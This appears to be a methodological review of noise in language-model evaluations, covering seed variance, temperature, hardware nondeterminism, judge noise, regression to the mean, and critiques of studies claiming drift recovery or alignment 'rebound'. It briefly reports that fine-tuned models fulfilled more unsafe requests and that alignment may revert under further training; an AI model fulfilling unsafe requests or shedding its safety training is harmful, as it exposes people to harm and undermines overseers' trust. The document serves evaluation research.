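Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks trying to explain small differences in accuracy between training recipes. Then they trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. The seed set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small matrices trained in place of the full weights. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation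 of 4.4. All three answered at temperature zero, so random sampling of tokens did not cause the spread. Every effect of data or recipe that the researchers had been interpreting from single runs was smaller than this range.

The paper describes training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions. This ratio is very uncertain because, with only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The spread also doesn't look like ordinary random variation. Two runs scored nearly the same, while the third did much worse on logic questions and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

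A researcher could easily have mistaken the variation in these scores for a return to baseline. The model scored 77.2 before fine-tuning, so a researcher who trained only with the second seed would have seen a drop of 8.5 points. Retraining with the third seed would then have restored 7.7 of those points, and the researcher might have credited whatever else they had changed in the meantime. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, at this level of noise, reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

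Other measures hardly changed between the same three models. All three reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and their median reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The share of Greek was near its maximum and had little room to vary, but length had no such limit. A researcher therefore needs to estimate seed variance for the behaviour under study, since an estimate for accuracy may not apply to it.

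Safety scores can vary with the seed too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, five times each with different seeds. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

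This was the most extreme case they found at a temperature of 0.7, where sampling noise adds to the effect of the seed. Even if the seed had no effect, sampling noise on 440 requests would spread five scores by roughly 3 to 5 points on average. The widest of the twenty spreads at this temperature would then be about 6 to 8 points, not far below the 9 they reported. Their results at temperature zero are better evidence about the seed, since it should cause nearly all the variation there. Fine-tuning still clearly raised the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled, for every combination of model and dataset. The seed changed the size of the increase, so it could make a follow-up look like a partial return to baseline but not a full one.

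Fraser and colleagues also tested the same models five times each. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more between tests than the original models' scores, possibly because a rate near zero has less room to vary than one nearer the middle. The perturbed and follow-up scores may therefore be noisier than the baseline, even when the baseline has very little noise.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, by Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), is narrower than its title suggests, because it tested only RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that classifies text instead of writing it. They fine-tuned it with five seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. What they call variance was 18.22 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but 0.07 on a task about duplicate questions. Their formula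 includes a square root, so these figures appear to be standard deviations in points. Such large differences between tasks make it hard to use a seed variance from another study, especially one of a very different kind of model.

Zhou and colleagues found that models with similar scores can answer many questions differently. On a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.83 points across seeds, but two models gave different answers to about 21% of the questions on average. $\sigma_{qt}^2$ describes this variation in answers to individual questions.

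Resampling a model's answers can change its score more than retraining the model does. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.2 points when the same models were retested with new sampling seeds, even with 32 answers per problem. Scores from three separate training runs of the paper's main method varied by only 0.3 points. None of these studies included enough training runs to establish a standard figure for the variance between training seeds.

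### What temperature does

Before a language model chooses a token, it gives each candidate $v$ a number $z_v$, called a logit. At temperature $T$, the probability of choosing that token is

$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between candidate tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, however small its lead, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

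Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses a request, and the model gives refusal a probability of 51%. If a researcher samples many answers at temperature 1, about 51% will be refusals, but with greedy decoding every answer will be a refusal. Suppose fine-tuning then lowers the probability to 49%, and later training raises it to 51% again. The sampled refusal rate falls by about 2 points and then rises again, a change that is hard to detect and probably unimportant. The greedy refusal rate for this request goes from 100% to 0% and back, as though the model had lost the behaviour completely and then recovered it.

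Some answers flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the net change in the score depends partly on luck. Sampling adds visible prediction noise, which the researcher can measure and average away. Greedy decoding hides this noise, because repeating the test on the same model should give the same score every time. Wang calls low temperatures and fixed seeds "brittle" ways to reduce noise, since they work only for the exact same model. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than question noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was similar. For pass-or-fail grades, the total depends only on the average pass rate, so a lower temperature that leaves this rate unchanged converts prediction noise into question noise.

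Temperature can also change the underlying rate. In Fraser and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, though the Mistral models showed no clear difference. If the baseline and follow-up are measured at one temperature and the perturbed score at another, the temperature difference alone can move the score away from the baseline and back.

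### Models that vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can affect which one the model outputs, and all the text after it may be different.

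Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models with greedy decoding on twelve setups that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in batch size (the number of requests processed together). In the common 16-bit format BF16, a small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the setups of 9.15 points on 30 competition problems from AIME 2024 and about 1 point on MATH500. The small number of AIME problems explains part of the difference, since one answer moves that score by 3.3 points. Reasoning models also write long answers, which give an early rounding error more chances to change the result. With the more precise 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation was zero on AIME and 0.12 points on MATH500.

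Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars for researchers with enough computing power, and FP32 for a single greedy run. Averaging over sampled answers reduces the effect of the hardware but doesn't remove it. With 64 sampled answers per problem, the same model's average accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation of less than 0.4 points across six setups in BF16.

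Researchers who use a model through a company's servers usually can't choose the setup. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen model was asked 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell the user about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

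Thinking Machines attributes differences between repeated runs to batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server and affects the order in which numbers are added. It says a language model normally repeats its calculation exactly if the whole batch of requests is the same. It rejects the common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that many calculations run in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. When the company used calculations that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test a server using them took 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work. Without this fix, a baseline score from a quiet hour and a follow-up score from a busy one can differ even if the model, the questions and the temperature are the same.

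A change in rounding can serve as a rough stand-in for a tiny, meaningless change to a model. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, with greedy decoding on the same hardware. The outputs differed on 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answers to 19% of the school mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The changes were concentrated where the two most likely tokens were nearly tied.

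If 19% of answers flip and each flip is equally likely to help or hurt, the net change in score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.19/100}$, or 4.4 points. This is about as large as the sampling noise that greedy decoding is meant to avoid. The questions a model "lost" after fine-tuning and "regained" later may also include many near-ties that could flip without any training.

### Noise from the judge

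Many evaluations use a second language model as a judge, and its grades may vary from one call to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when judges graded the same material repeatedly, 55.3% of the variance in their scores reflected stable differences between questions, and 44.7% was noise within questions. A single grade therefore has a reliability of about 0.55. If the errors are independent, averaging five grades raises this to about 0.86.

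A judge can also be consistently strict or lenient, and repeated grading doesn't correct that. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three judge models and found that scores for the same answer differed two to four times as much between judges as between runs of the same judge. On a measure of how faithful answers were to their sources, one judge gave an average of 0.898 and another 0.823. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 73% of the variance in the average score on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, to terms that involve the choice of judge, and less than 0.5% to repeated grading. *CyclicJudge* (2026) likewise found that differences between judges dominated the benchmark scores it studied. It also found less prediction noise in stronger models, so the judge may account for a growing share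 of the error as models improve.

If the same judge grades the baseline, the perturbed responses and the follow-up, any constant strictness cancels out in the comparison. If the judge changes partway through, for instance after a provider update, the scores can shift while the model stays the same. A bias that depends on the text is harder to remove. In the AILuminate data, 16.7% of the variance came from judges disagreeing more about some responses than others. A perturbation changes the kind of text a model writes, so a judge may grade the baseline responses accurately but not the perturbed ones. One judge described later made this error and reported recoveries that had not happened. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its grades more repeatable, but it can then make the same mistake every time.

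### Rare behaviours

Noise is especially misleading when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model never produced some harmful response before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning permanently raised the rate to 2%. The chance of seeing no cases in 50 independent responses is

$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

If a fine-tuned model shows a behaviour in 2% of its responses, 36% of follow-up tests with 50 responses would show no cases, which looks like a complete return to baseline. If a researcher tests the model twice with 50 responses each time, there is about a 23% chance that the behaviour will appear in the first test but not in the second. With 100 responses, the chance of seeing no cases is still 13%, and it takes 149 responses to bring it below 5%.

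The usual standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is zero when the observed rate $\hat p$ is zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The rule of three is a better guide. It puts the upper 95% limit for the true rate at about $3/n$ when there are no cases in $n$ independent responses. For 50 responses, this limit is 6%, three times the true rate in the example. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the rule to 1,000 reasoning traces from before fine-tuning. None were in Greek, so the upper limit for the true rate was 0.3%.

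The baseline is uncertain too. A model that has always shown a harmful behaviour 2% of the time could produce no cases in 50 responses before fine-tuning, two cases after it and none at follow-up. These results would suggest that fine-tuning introduced the behaviour and that it later disappeared, even though the rate never changed.

Whether to collect new prompts or more answers to the old ones depends on how the behaviour is spread across prompts. If every prompt has a 2% chance of triggering it, fifty new prompts and fifty new answers to the old prompts are equally useful. But if 2% of prompts trigger it every time and the rest never do, a random set of 50 prompts has a 36% chance of containing no triggers. If it contains none, collecting 100 answers to each prompt would give 5,000 responses without a single case, and only new prompts could reveal the behaviour. A researcher who applied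 the rule of three to the number of responses instead of the number of prompts would wrongly put the upper limit on the behaviour's rate at 0.06%.

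## Why change tends to run against the starting score

If researchers plot the change from each score to the next against the starting score, the plot will tend to slope downward even when the scores are unrelated random numbers. This happens even if they use every score instead of selecting extreme ones. They can mistake the slope for evidence that something in the model pulls its behaviour back to its usual level, because such a process should also move the scores furthest from that level back the most.

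### One error in two places

Suppose a researcher measures the same thing twice. Each score is an underlying rate plus an error, so the change between them is

$$x_2-x_1=(\mu_2-\mu_1)+\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1$$

The error $\varepsilon_1$ is part of the starting score and, with a minus sign, part of the change. If luck raised the starting score by 3 points, it lowered the change by 3 points.

In the simplest case the underlying rate never moves, and the two errors are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance between the change and the starting score is then $-\sigma^2$, and the change has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. This gives

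$$\text{slope}=\frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}=-1,\qquad \text{correlation}=\frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma\cdot\sqrt2\,\sigma}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx-0.71$$

A slope of −1 means that a score 5 points above the mean falls by 5 points on average. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is about −0.69 if the errors follow a normal distribution.

Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory Effects ...*, showed that change can run against the starting score even in random data. Many studies of brain stimulation had reported that its effect depends on how well people perform without it. Lega and colleagues generated a "before" and an "after" score for 50 imaginary people from unrelated random numbers. The average didn't change, but the change in each person's score correlated −0.67 with the "before"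 score. When they split the people at the median "before" score, the lower half improved and the upper half declined, and both changes were statistically significant (p = 0.008).

The same pattern misled researchers testing drugs for high blood pressure. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable and Subsequent Change*, many trials found that blood pressure fell more in patients who started with higher pressure, so researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for them. The association disappeared under more suitable analyses.

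Real scores usually contain some lasting differences as well as error, which makes the artefact smaller. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the general formula. If the two scores have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlate at $\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(x_2-x_1,\;x_1)=\frac{\rho s_2-s_1}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2}}$$

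If the starting and later scores have equal standard deviations, the correlation between starting score and change is $-\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. This is −0.5 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and −0.22 when $\rho$ is 0.9. Researchers who find a negative correlation between starting score and change should therefore compare it with this value instead of zero.

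The formula also shows what happens when the second set of scores is much less spread out than the first. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the refusal rates of ten models to anywhere between 10% and 60%, and after further training all ten refuse about 80% of requests. The correlation between the change and the starting score will be nearly −1. We can tell that the models really did converge because the spread of their scores shrank from tens of points to almost nothing. Noise alone would have left the spread about the same.

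Lega and colleagues credit Oldham with a method that uses this difference by correlating the change with the average of the two scores instead of the starting score. The covariance is then $(s_2^2-s_1^2)/2$, which is zero if the spread stays the same. The method can fail if the amount of error changes between the two measurements, and Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuned models' scores often vary more from test to test than the original models' scores. Less noise at follow-up could look like convergence. The method can also miss a real restoring process if new disturbances spread the scores out as fast as the process pulls them together.

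Adjusting for the starting score can create a different false result, as in Lord's paradox. Suppose larger models have always refused more often than smaller ones, and a researcher tests whether they also recover more from the same perturbed score. If a large model and a small one score the same on the first test, the large one will tend to score higher on a second test and the small one lower, even though neither has changed. Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate in latent change score models*, suggest repeating the analysis backwards, measuring change from the later score to the earlier one. A real effect of size on recovery should switch sign, but an apparent effect due to regression to the mean should not.

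### What error adds to a real return

A restoring process can exist in noisy data, and the slope then reflects both. Suppose the underlying rate moves around a usual level $m$ according to

$$\mu_{t+1}-m=\varphi\,(\mu_t-m)+u_t$$

where $u_t$ is a new disturbance and $\varphi$ is the persistence, the share of a displacement that survives to the next measurement. If $\varphi$ is 1, nothing pulls the rate back. If it is 0.8, the rate loses a fifth of its distance from $m$ at every step.

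Error increases the variance of the starting score but has no connection with the next score. It therefore shrinks the slope of the next score on the current one from $\varphi$ to $\varphi r$, where $r$ is the reliability. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, describe this bias for repeated measurements of one person. Subtracting the starting score to get the change lowers the slope by exactly 1:

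$$\text{slope of change on start}=\varphi r-1$$

| Persistence $\varphi$ | Reliability 1 | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pull) | 0 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.44 | −0.76 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.65 | −0.85 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When scores have a reliability of 0.3, the slope of change against starting score is −0.70 even if none of the models change. That is steeper than the slope for a perfectly measured process that loses half its displacement at every step. Smaller measurement errors also matter. Schuurman and colleagues attributed roughly 30 to 50% of the variance in eight women's daily mood ratings to measurement error, depending on the woman, and ignoring it made the women's moods seem much less persistent than they were.

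Ecologists have the same problem when they ask whether animals die faster in crowded places. *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea* explains that errors in counting shellfish flatten the line that predicts later density from earlier density, which exaggerates the effect of crowding.

A researcher who knows the reliability can remove the bias by solving the equation for $\varphi$. For example, a slope of −0.44 and a reliability of 0.7 give a persistence of (1 − 0.44)/0.7 = 0.8. Lega and colleagues describe an equivalent correction by Blomqvist and recommend estimating the reliability from separate data.

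This correction cannot help when the slope is close to −1. The underlying rate may then have moved and returned completely before the next measurement, or it may never have moved. Schuurman and colleagues point out that error and real disturbances differ only in whether they carry over to later measurements, so the data can't separate them when nothing carries over.

### Short series

The slope is also biased when a researcher fits it to a few scores from a single series. In a random walk, each score equals the previous one plus a random step that doesn't depend on it, so the slope should be zero. But the score after the highest one in a series can only be lower, and the score after the lowest can only be higher. These unavoidable reversals make up a large part of the data in a short series.

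Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, compared several ways of estimating persistence in series of 10 to 100 measurements. When the true persistence was positive, the estimates were generally too low, and with only ten measurements every method performed poorly. For one common estimator, they give an approximate bias of $-(1+4\varphi)/T$, where $\varphi$ is the true persistence and $T$ is the number of measurements. In an earlier simulation they cite, the bias was −0.73 with six measurements and a true persistence of 0.9, so a process that kept 90% of its displacement at each step would have seemed, on average, to keep only 17%.

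The table shows the slope of change on starting score for three processes with no restoring force. Each series has eight scores, which give seven changes. The slopes are what a researcher would get by combining many such series, with each measured from its own average.

| What produces the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Independent errors around a fixed level | −1.14 |
| A steady rise of half a standard deviation of the noise per step, plus independent errors | −0.53 |
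| A random walk without measurement error | −0.38 |

Even a score that rises steadily and never returns to baseline has a clearly negative slope if the measurements are noisy. A single series can also differ widely from these averages. For eight independent scores, the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so values from −1.8 to −0.4 would not be unusual.

### Drift in conversations

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted this kind of slope to conversations. They studied context drift, in which a model gradually departs from the user's original goal during a conversation. They argue that drift settles around an equilibrium because restoring forces counteract it, whereas many researchers expect it to build up without limit.

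They measured drift by comparing the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the whole conversation. At turn $t$, the tested model gives each possible next token $y$ a probability $q_t(y)$ and the reference model gives it $p_t(y)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence combines the differences into one number:

$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

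The divergence between the two models is zero when they assign identical probabilities. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and a formal academic tone. At each turn, they also received an instruction that conflicted with the rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another experiment, models played customers of a shop or an airline in τ-bench, a test of AI agents that serve customers. Both experiments included a version in which models were reminded of the goal or the rules at set turns.

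To test for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues fitted the line

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\text{noise}$$

They interpret a negative $b$ as a restoring force and $-a/b$ as the equilibrium. The table gives their six results alongside the values expected from independent noise. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the changes that the line explains.

| Model and condition | Slope $b$ | $R^2$ | Spearman |
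|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no reminders | −0.96 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.25 | 0.63 | −0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no reminders | −1.05 | 0.49 | −0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reminders | −1.01 | 0.28 | −0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reminders | −1.43 | 0.72 | −0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reminders | −2.44 | 0.54 | −0.82 |
| Independent noise, long series | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

Dongre and colleagues describe the Spearman correlations as below −0.7 and take them as further support for a restoring force. Two of the six correlations are weaker than that. The six average −0.70, and the $R^2$ values average 0.53. Independent noise alone would also produce a correlation of −0.7.

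The number of data points behind each line is not reported, but the correlations indicate that it is seven. With seven untied pairs, Spearman's correlation is always a multiple of 1/28, and all six reported values are. A single series of eight turns, the length of the rewriting task, gives seven pairs. The median slope is −1.15, and eight independent scores would give −1.14 on average.

The paper reports that the slope stayed negative within confidence intervals based on resampling whole conversations. This shows that the slope differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with −1. Averaging several conversations turn by turn wouldn't remove the artefact either, because the averaged errors would still be independent across turns.

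GPT-4.1 is the reference model, so its results compare it with itself and there should be little or no drift to correct. The paper describes its divergence as negligible. Yet without reminders, its slope is nearly as steep as Llama-3.1-70B's, which suggests that the method indicates a restoring force whether or not one exists.

The slopes also fit poorly with the proposed theory, in which the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor between 0 and 1 each turn. That factor corresponds to $1+b$, the apparent persistence, so the slope should be between −1 and 0. Only one of the six slopes is in this range. It gives a factor of 0.04, which would mean that 96% of a displacement disappears within a single turn. If the return were gradual, a high divergence would be followed by others that were still high but less so.

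A slope of −2.44 implies that each displacement reverses direction and grows, which would not happen around a stable equilibrium. Independent noise would rarely produce such a steep slope either. The other figures for this line imply that the divergence changed by more than 10 units between the last two turns, compared with an estimated equilibrium of about 18, and one large jump can dominate a line fitted to seven points. Dongre and colleagues note that all the models changed their behaviour at turn 8, when the conflicting instructions became impossible to reconcile.

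Their measure uses the probabilities of all possible tokens, so it is less affected by chance than scoring a single sampled answer. But the conversation so far still depends on earlier random choices, and the conflicting instruction changes from turn to turn. Some turns will therefore separate the two models more than others, even if no force pulls them back together afterwards.

The paper's finding that divergence stays bounded doesn't depend on the slope. In τ-bench, divergence remained within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns, and in some cases fell slightly. This is evidence against runaway drift in those conversations, but it doesn't show that something restored the model, because a divergence that depends mostly on the two models and the current turn would also stay bounded. Longer conversations may be different. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites several studies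 in which models followed their instructions less as conversations grew longer, including one that found substantial drift within eight rounds.

The evidence that reminders work is stronger, because it comes from comparing conversations with and without them. Dongre and colleagues chose the turns for the reminders in advance, so they didn't step in only when divergence was unusually high. In τ-bench, reminders lowered the average divergence of the three tested models by 6 to 12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the responses matched the goal rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The results were less consistent in the rewriting task, where the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. If reminders do reduce drift, that shows that an outside correction works, not that a model returns to baseline on its own.

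### Test questions that improve and decline

The same artefact appears when a researcher follows individual test questions instead of turns in a conversation. Questions with the lowest starting scores tend to improve, and those with the highest tend to decline. After a perturbation, this can make a model appear to recover best on the questions where its scores fell most.

In the comparison of model versions described earlier, Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax introduced in 1991 to judge whether a patient in psychotherapy had really changed. He treated each of 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, as a patient. Its score was the share of ten sampled answers that were correct. The index divides the change in this share by the error expected in a difference between two scores:

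$$\mathrm{RCI}=\frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SEM}_1^2+\mathrm{SEM}_2^2}},\qquad \mathrm{SEM}=s\sqrt{1-r}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores across questions and $r$ is their reliability, which Cacioli estimated by repeatedly splitting the ten answers into two groups of five. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the reliabilities were 0.973 and 0.966 and the combined error was 0.085. A score therefore had to change by more than 0.167 to count as reliably different, which means at least two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten.

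Cacioli then sorted the questions by the older version's accuracy. Of 454 questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none reliably declined. Of 187 that it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, none reliably improved and 105 reliably declined. The comparison of Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 showed the same pattern, with about four in five questions changing at each end. Cacioli partly attributes this pattern to what he calls regression toward the middle of the accuracy range.

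### Floors and ceilings

The two zeros in the Llama results are almost inevitable. A question with no correct answers out of ten cannot get worse, and one with a single correct answer can lose only that one, which is too small a change to count as reliable. Only a question with two correct answers could have declined reliably, by dropping to none. Similarly, a question with nine or ten correct answers has no room for a reliable improvement.

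A second reason is how Cacioli chose which questions to analyse. He left out those that both versions always got wrong or both always got right, because he could not detect any change in them. This removed 1,048 of the 2,000 questions for Llama. A question that the older version always got wrong stayed in the analysis only if the newer version got it right at least once, so all the questions of this kind that remained showed at least some improvement.

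Suppose both versions have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, and the older one gets it wrong ten times out of ten. In ten attempts, the newer version has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer, which keeps the question in the analysis, and a 26% chance of at least two, which counts as a reliable improvement. About 40% of the questions that stay in will therefore seem to have reliably improved, although neither version is better. Cacioli found improvements in 36% of the low-accuracy Llama questions. The similarity shows that noise and the exclusion rule can together produce much of the pattern, but it doesn't prove that nothing changed, because his questions had many different pass rates.

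Floors also affect whole-model scores. Suppose fine-tuning permanently reduces a model's refusal rate to 2%, and the model happens to refuse none of the 50 requests in a test. Its score on a second such test can't be lower, and has a 64% chance of being higher. That rise could be mistaken for the first sign that the model's earlier disposition to refuse is returning.

Clifton and Clifton warn that floors and ceilings distort measures of change. Stroke researchers have debated this problem at length in connection with the proportional recovery rule, which holds that patients regain a roughly constant share of the function they lost. Critics objected that subtracting the first score creates a correlation between that score and the change, and that many patients reach the top of the scale, which limits how much their scores can rise. In a reply to these concerns, *Proportional Recovery After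 Stroke* shows that predicting recovery from initial impairment is equivalent to predicting the final score from the initial score, since the two slopes always sum to 1. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* also defends the rule, but treats it as a regression model because the correlation between baseline and change can be misleading. Neither formulation removes measurement error, so evidence of recovery still has to exceed what measurement error alone would produce if unchanged patients were measured twice.

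### Telling real changes from noise

Cacioli's threshold allows too little for chance on questions of medium difficulty. It uses the same standard error for every question, about 0.06 for a single score. This is an average that includes the many questions Llama 3 always got right or always got wrong, whose scores had no visible error. But if a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the share of correct answers out of ten has a standard error of 0.16. Even if nothing has changed between the two versions, their scores on such a question will differ by at least two answers about half the time. The index counts a difference that large as a reliable change, so its false positive rate on these questions is about 50% instead of the intended 5%. Cacioli acknowledges that using a single error is a limitation. He reports finding even more changes when he estimated the error separately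 by difficulty, and concludes that his main analysis was conservative, but the calculation above implies that it overcounts changes on questions of medium difficulty.

He also compared his results with 1,000 random permutations of the version labels. For Llama, he reports 321 improvements and 270 declines, both above 229, a threshold that chance would exceed only 5% of the time. For Qwen, the threshold was 299, and the 306 improvements exceeded it but the 254 declines did not.

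These permutations probably didn't test whether the changes were larger than noise. Cacioli describes them as "block-level", which suggests that he swapped all ten answers to a question together. This reverses the direction of a change but leaves its size the same, so the test can only detect an imbalance between improvements and declines. The limits fit this explanation. If 426 questions changed and each was equally likely to improve or decline, the 95th percentile for improvements would be about 230. For Qwen's 560 changes, it would be about 299. The paper gives 426 as the number of changed Llama questions in one place, but the improvements and declines above add up to 591. If only 426 questions had changed, improvements and declines could not both exceed 229.

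The size of the changes is better evidence that many were real. Among the questions the index marked as changed, the median change was 0.50 for Llama and 0.90 for Qwen. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores would differ by five or more answers out of ten only about 4% of the time, and by nine almost never. Most of the Qwen changes must therefore reflect real differences between the two versions.

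These real changes can still produce the same pattern as noise. If training a new version reshuffles which questions a model can answer, scores can only rise on questions the old version always got wrong and only fall on those it always got right. The change then runs against the starting score without measurement error or a force pulling each question toward the middle. Lega and colleagues mention a related limit of Blomqvist's correction, which removes the effect of measurement error but not the effect of real differences in how people respond to a treatment.

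Cacioli argues that regression to the mean can't fully explain the pattern, mainly because it would affect every subject alike, and the two model families did not improve in the same subjects. Llama 3.1 improved on more questions than it declined on in economics, law and psychology, but had only 0.66 improvements for every decline in physics. Qwen 3 had more improvements than declines in economics, physics and psychology, but only 0.80 improvements for every decline in law.

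That is true only if the questions in each subject start from similar scores. A subject in which the older version did well has more questions with room to decline, and the two model families may have been strong in different subjects. Comparing subjects among questions with the same starting accuracy would test this. The differences between subjects were statistically significant but small. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.12 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen.

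The threshold also affects the comparison with greedy decoding, which missed 42% of the changes that the index counted as reliable. Some of those missed changes may have been noise in the ten sampled answers. Greedy decoding also marked about 5% of the questions without a reliable change as changed. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 25%, but based on the counts, 25% is the share of the marked questions that had no reliable change.

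Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, repeated this kind of study with newer models and a stricter test for change. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions each, 50 times per question. A difference counted as a reliable change only if it was at least 20 points and passed a significance test adjusted for the number of questions. They also chose benchmarks where scores had more room to move in both directions. They rejected MMLU-Pro, for example, because too few of its questions had scores between 10% and 90%.

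To compare their results with chance, they pooled two models' answers to each question, 100 in total, and randomly divided them between the models again. Unlike swapping whole blocks, this removes any real difference between the models and leaves only sampling noise. In at least 95% of these random divisions, no question passed the test. In the real data, 12 to 24% of the questions passed, and every comparison included both improvements and declines.

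Their results also include a real reversal. On a set of 100 hard mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 45.7% for GPT-5.4 to 53.0% for GPT-5.5, then fell to 48.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 5,000 answers per model, prediction noise contributes at most about one point to each difference, so it cannot explain the rise or the fall on these problems. Accuracy changed reliably on 23% of the problems between the first two versions and on 24% between the last two, but on only 15% between the first and the last. Accuracy on some problems therefore moved in one direction and then back. More than half of the average gain disappeared, but a return on this scale doesn't require a stored disposition. Three versions whose abilities varied independently would show a reversal two-thirds of the time, just like three noisy measurements of an unchanged model.

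## Fine-tuned models that revert under further training

Some of the strongest claims that models return to baseline come from studies that fine-tune a model twice, first toward a behaviour and then away from it. Ji and colleagues call the tendency to revert elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of behaviour. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's return toward that distribution, which they say is faster after deeper alignment. Their formal definition of elasticity also requires the reversal to take far less data than the alignment it undoes.

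### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token with probability $p$ needs a code of about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Ji and colleagues use this to treat training as the joint compression of three datasets: the pre-training data $D_1$, a much smaller alignment dataset $D_2$, and a still smaller set of new data $D_3$. They derive that as $D_3$ grows, the compression rate of the alignment data changes roughly $|D_1|/|D_2|$ times as fast as that of the pre-training data. If $D_1$ is a million times larger than $D_2$, a little further training should disturb the alignment data about a million times as much as the pre-training data.

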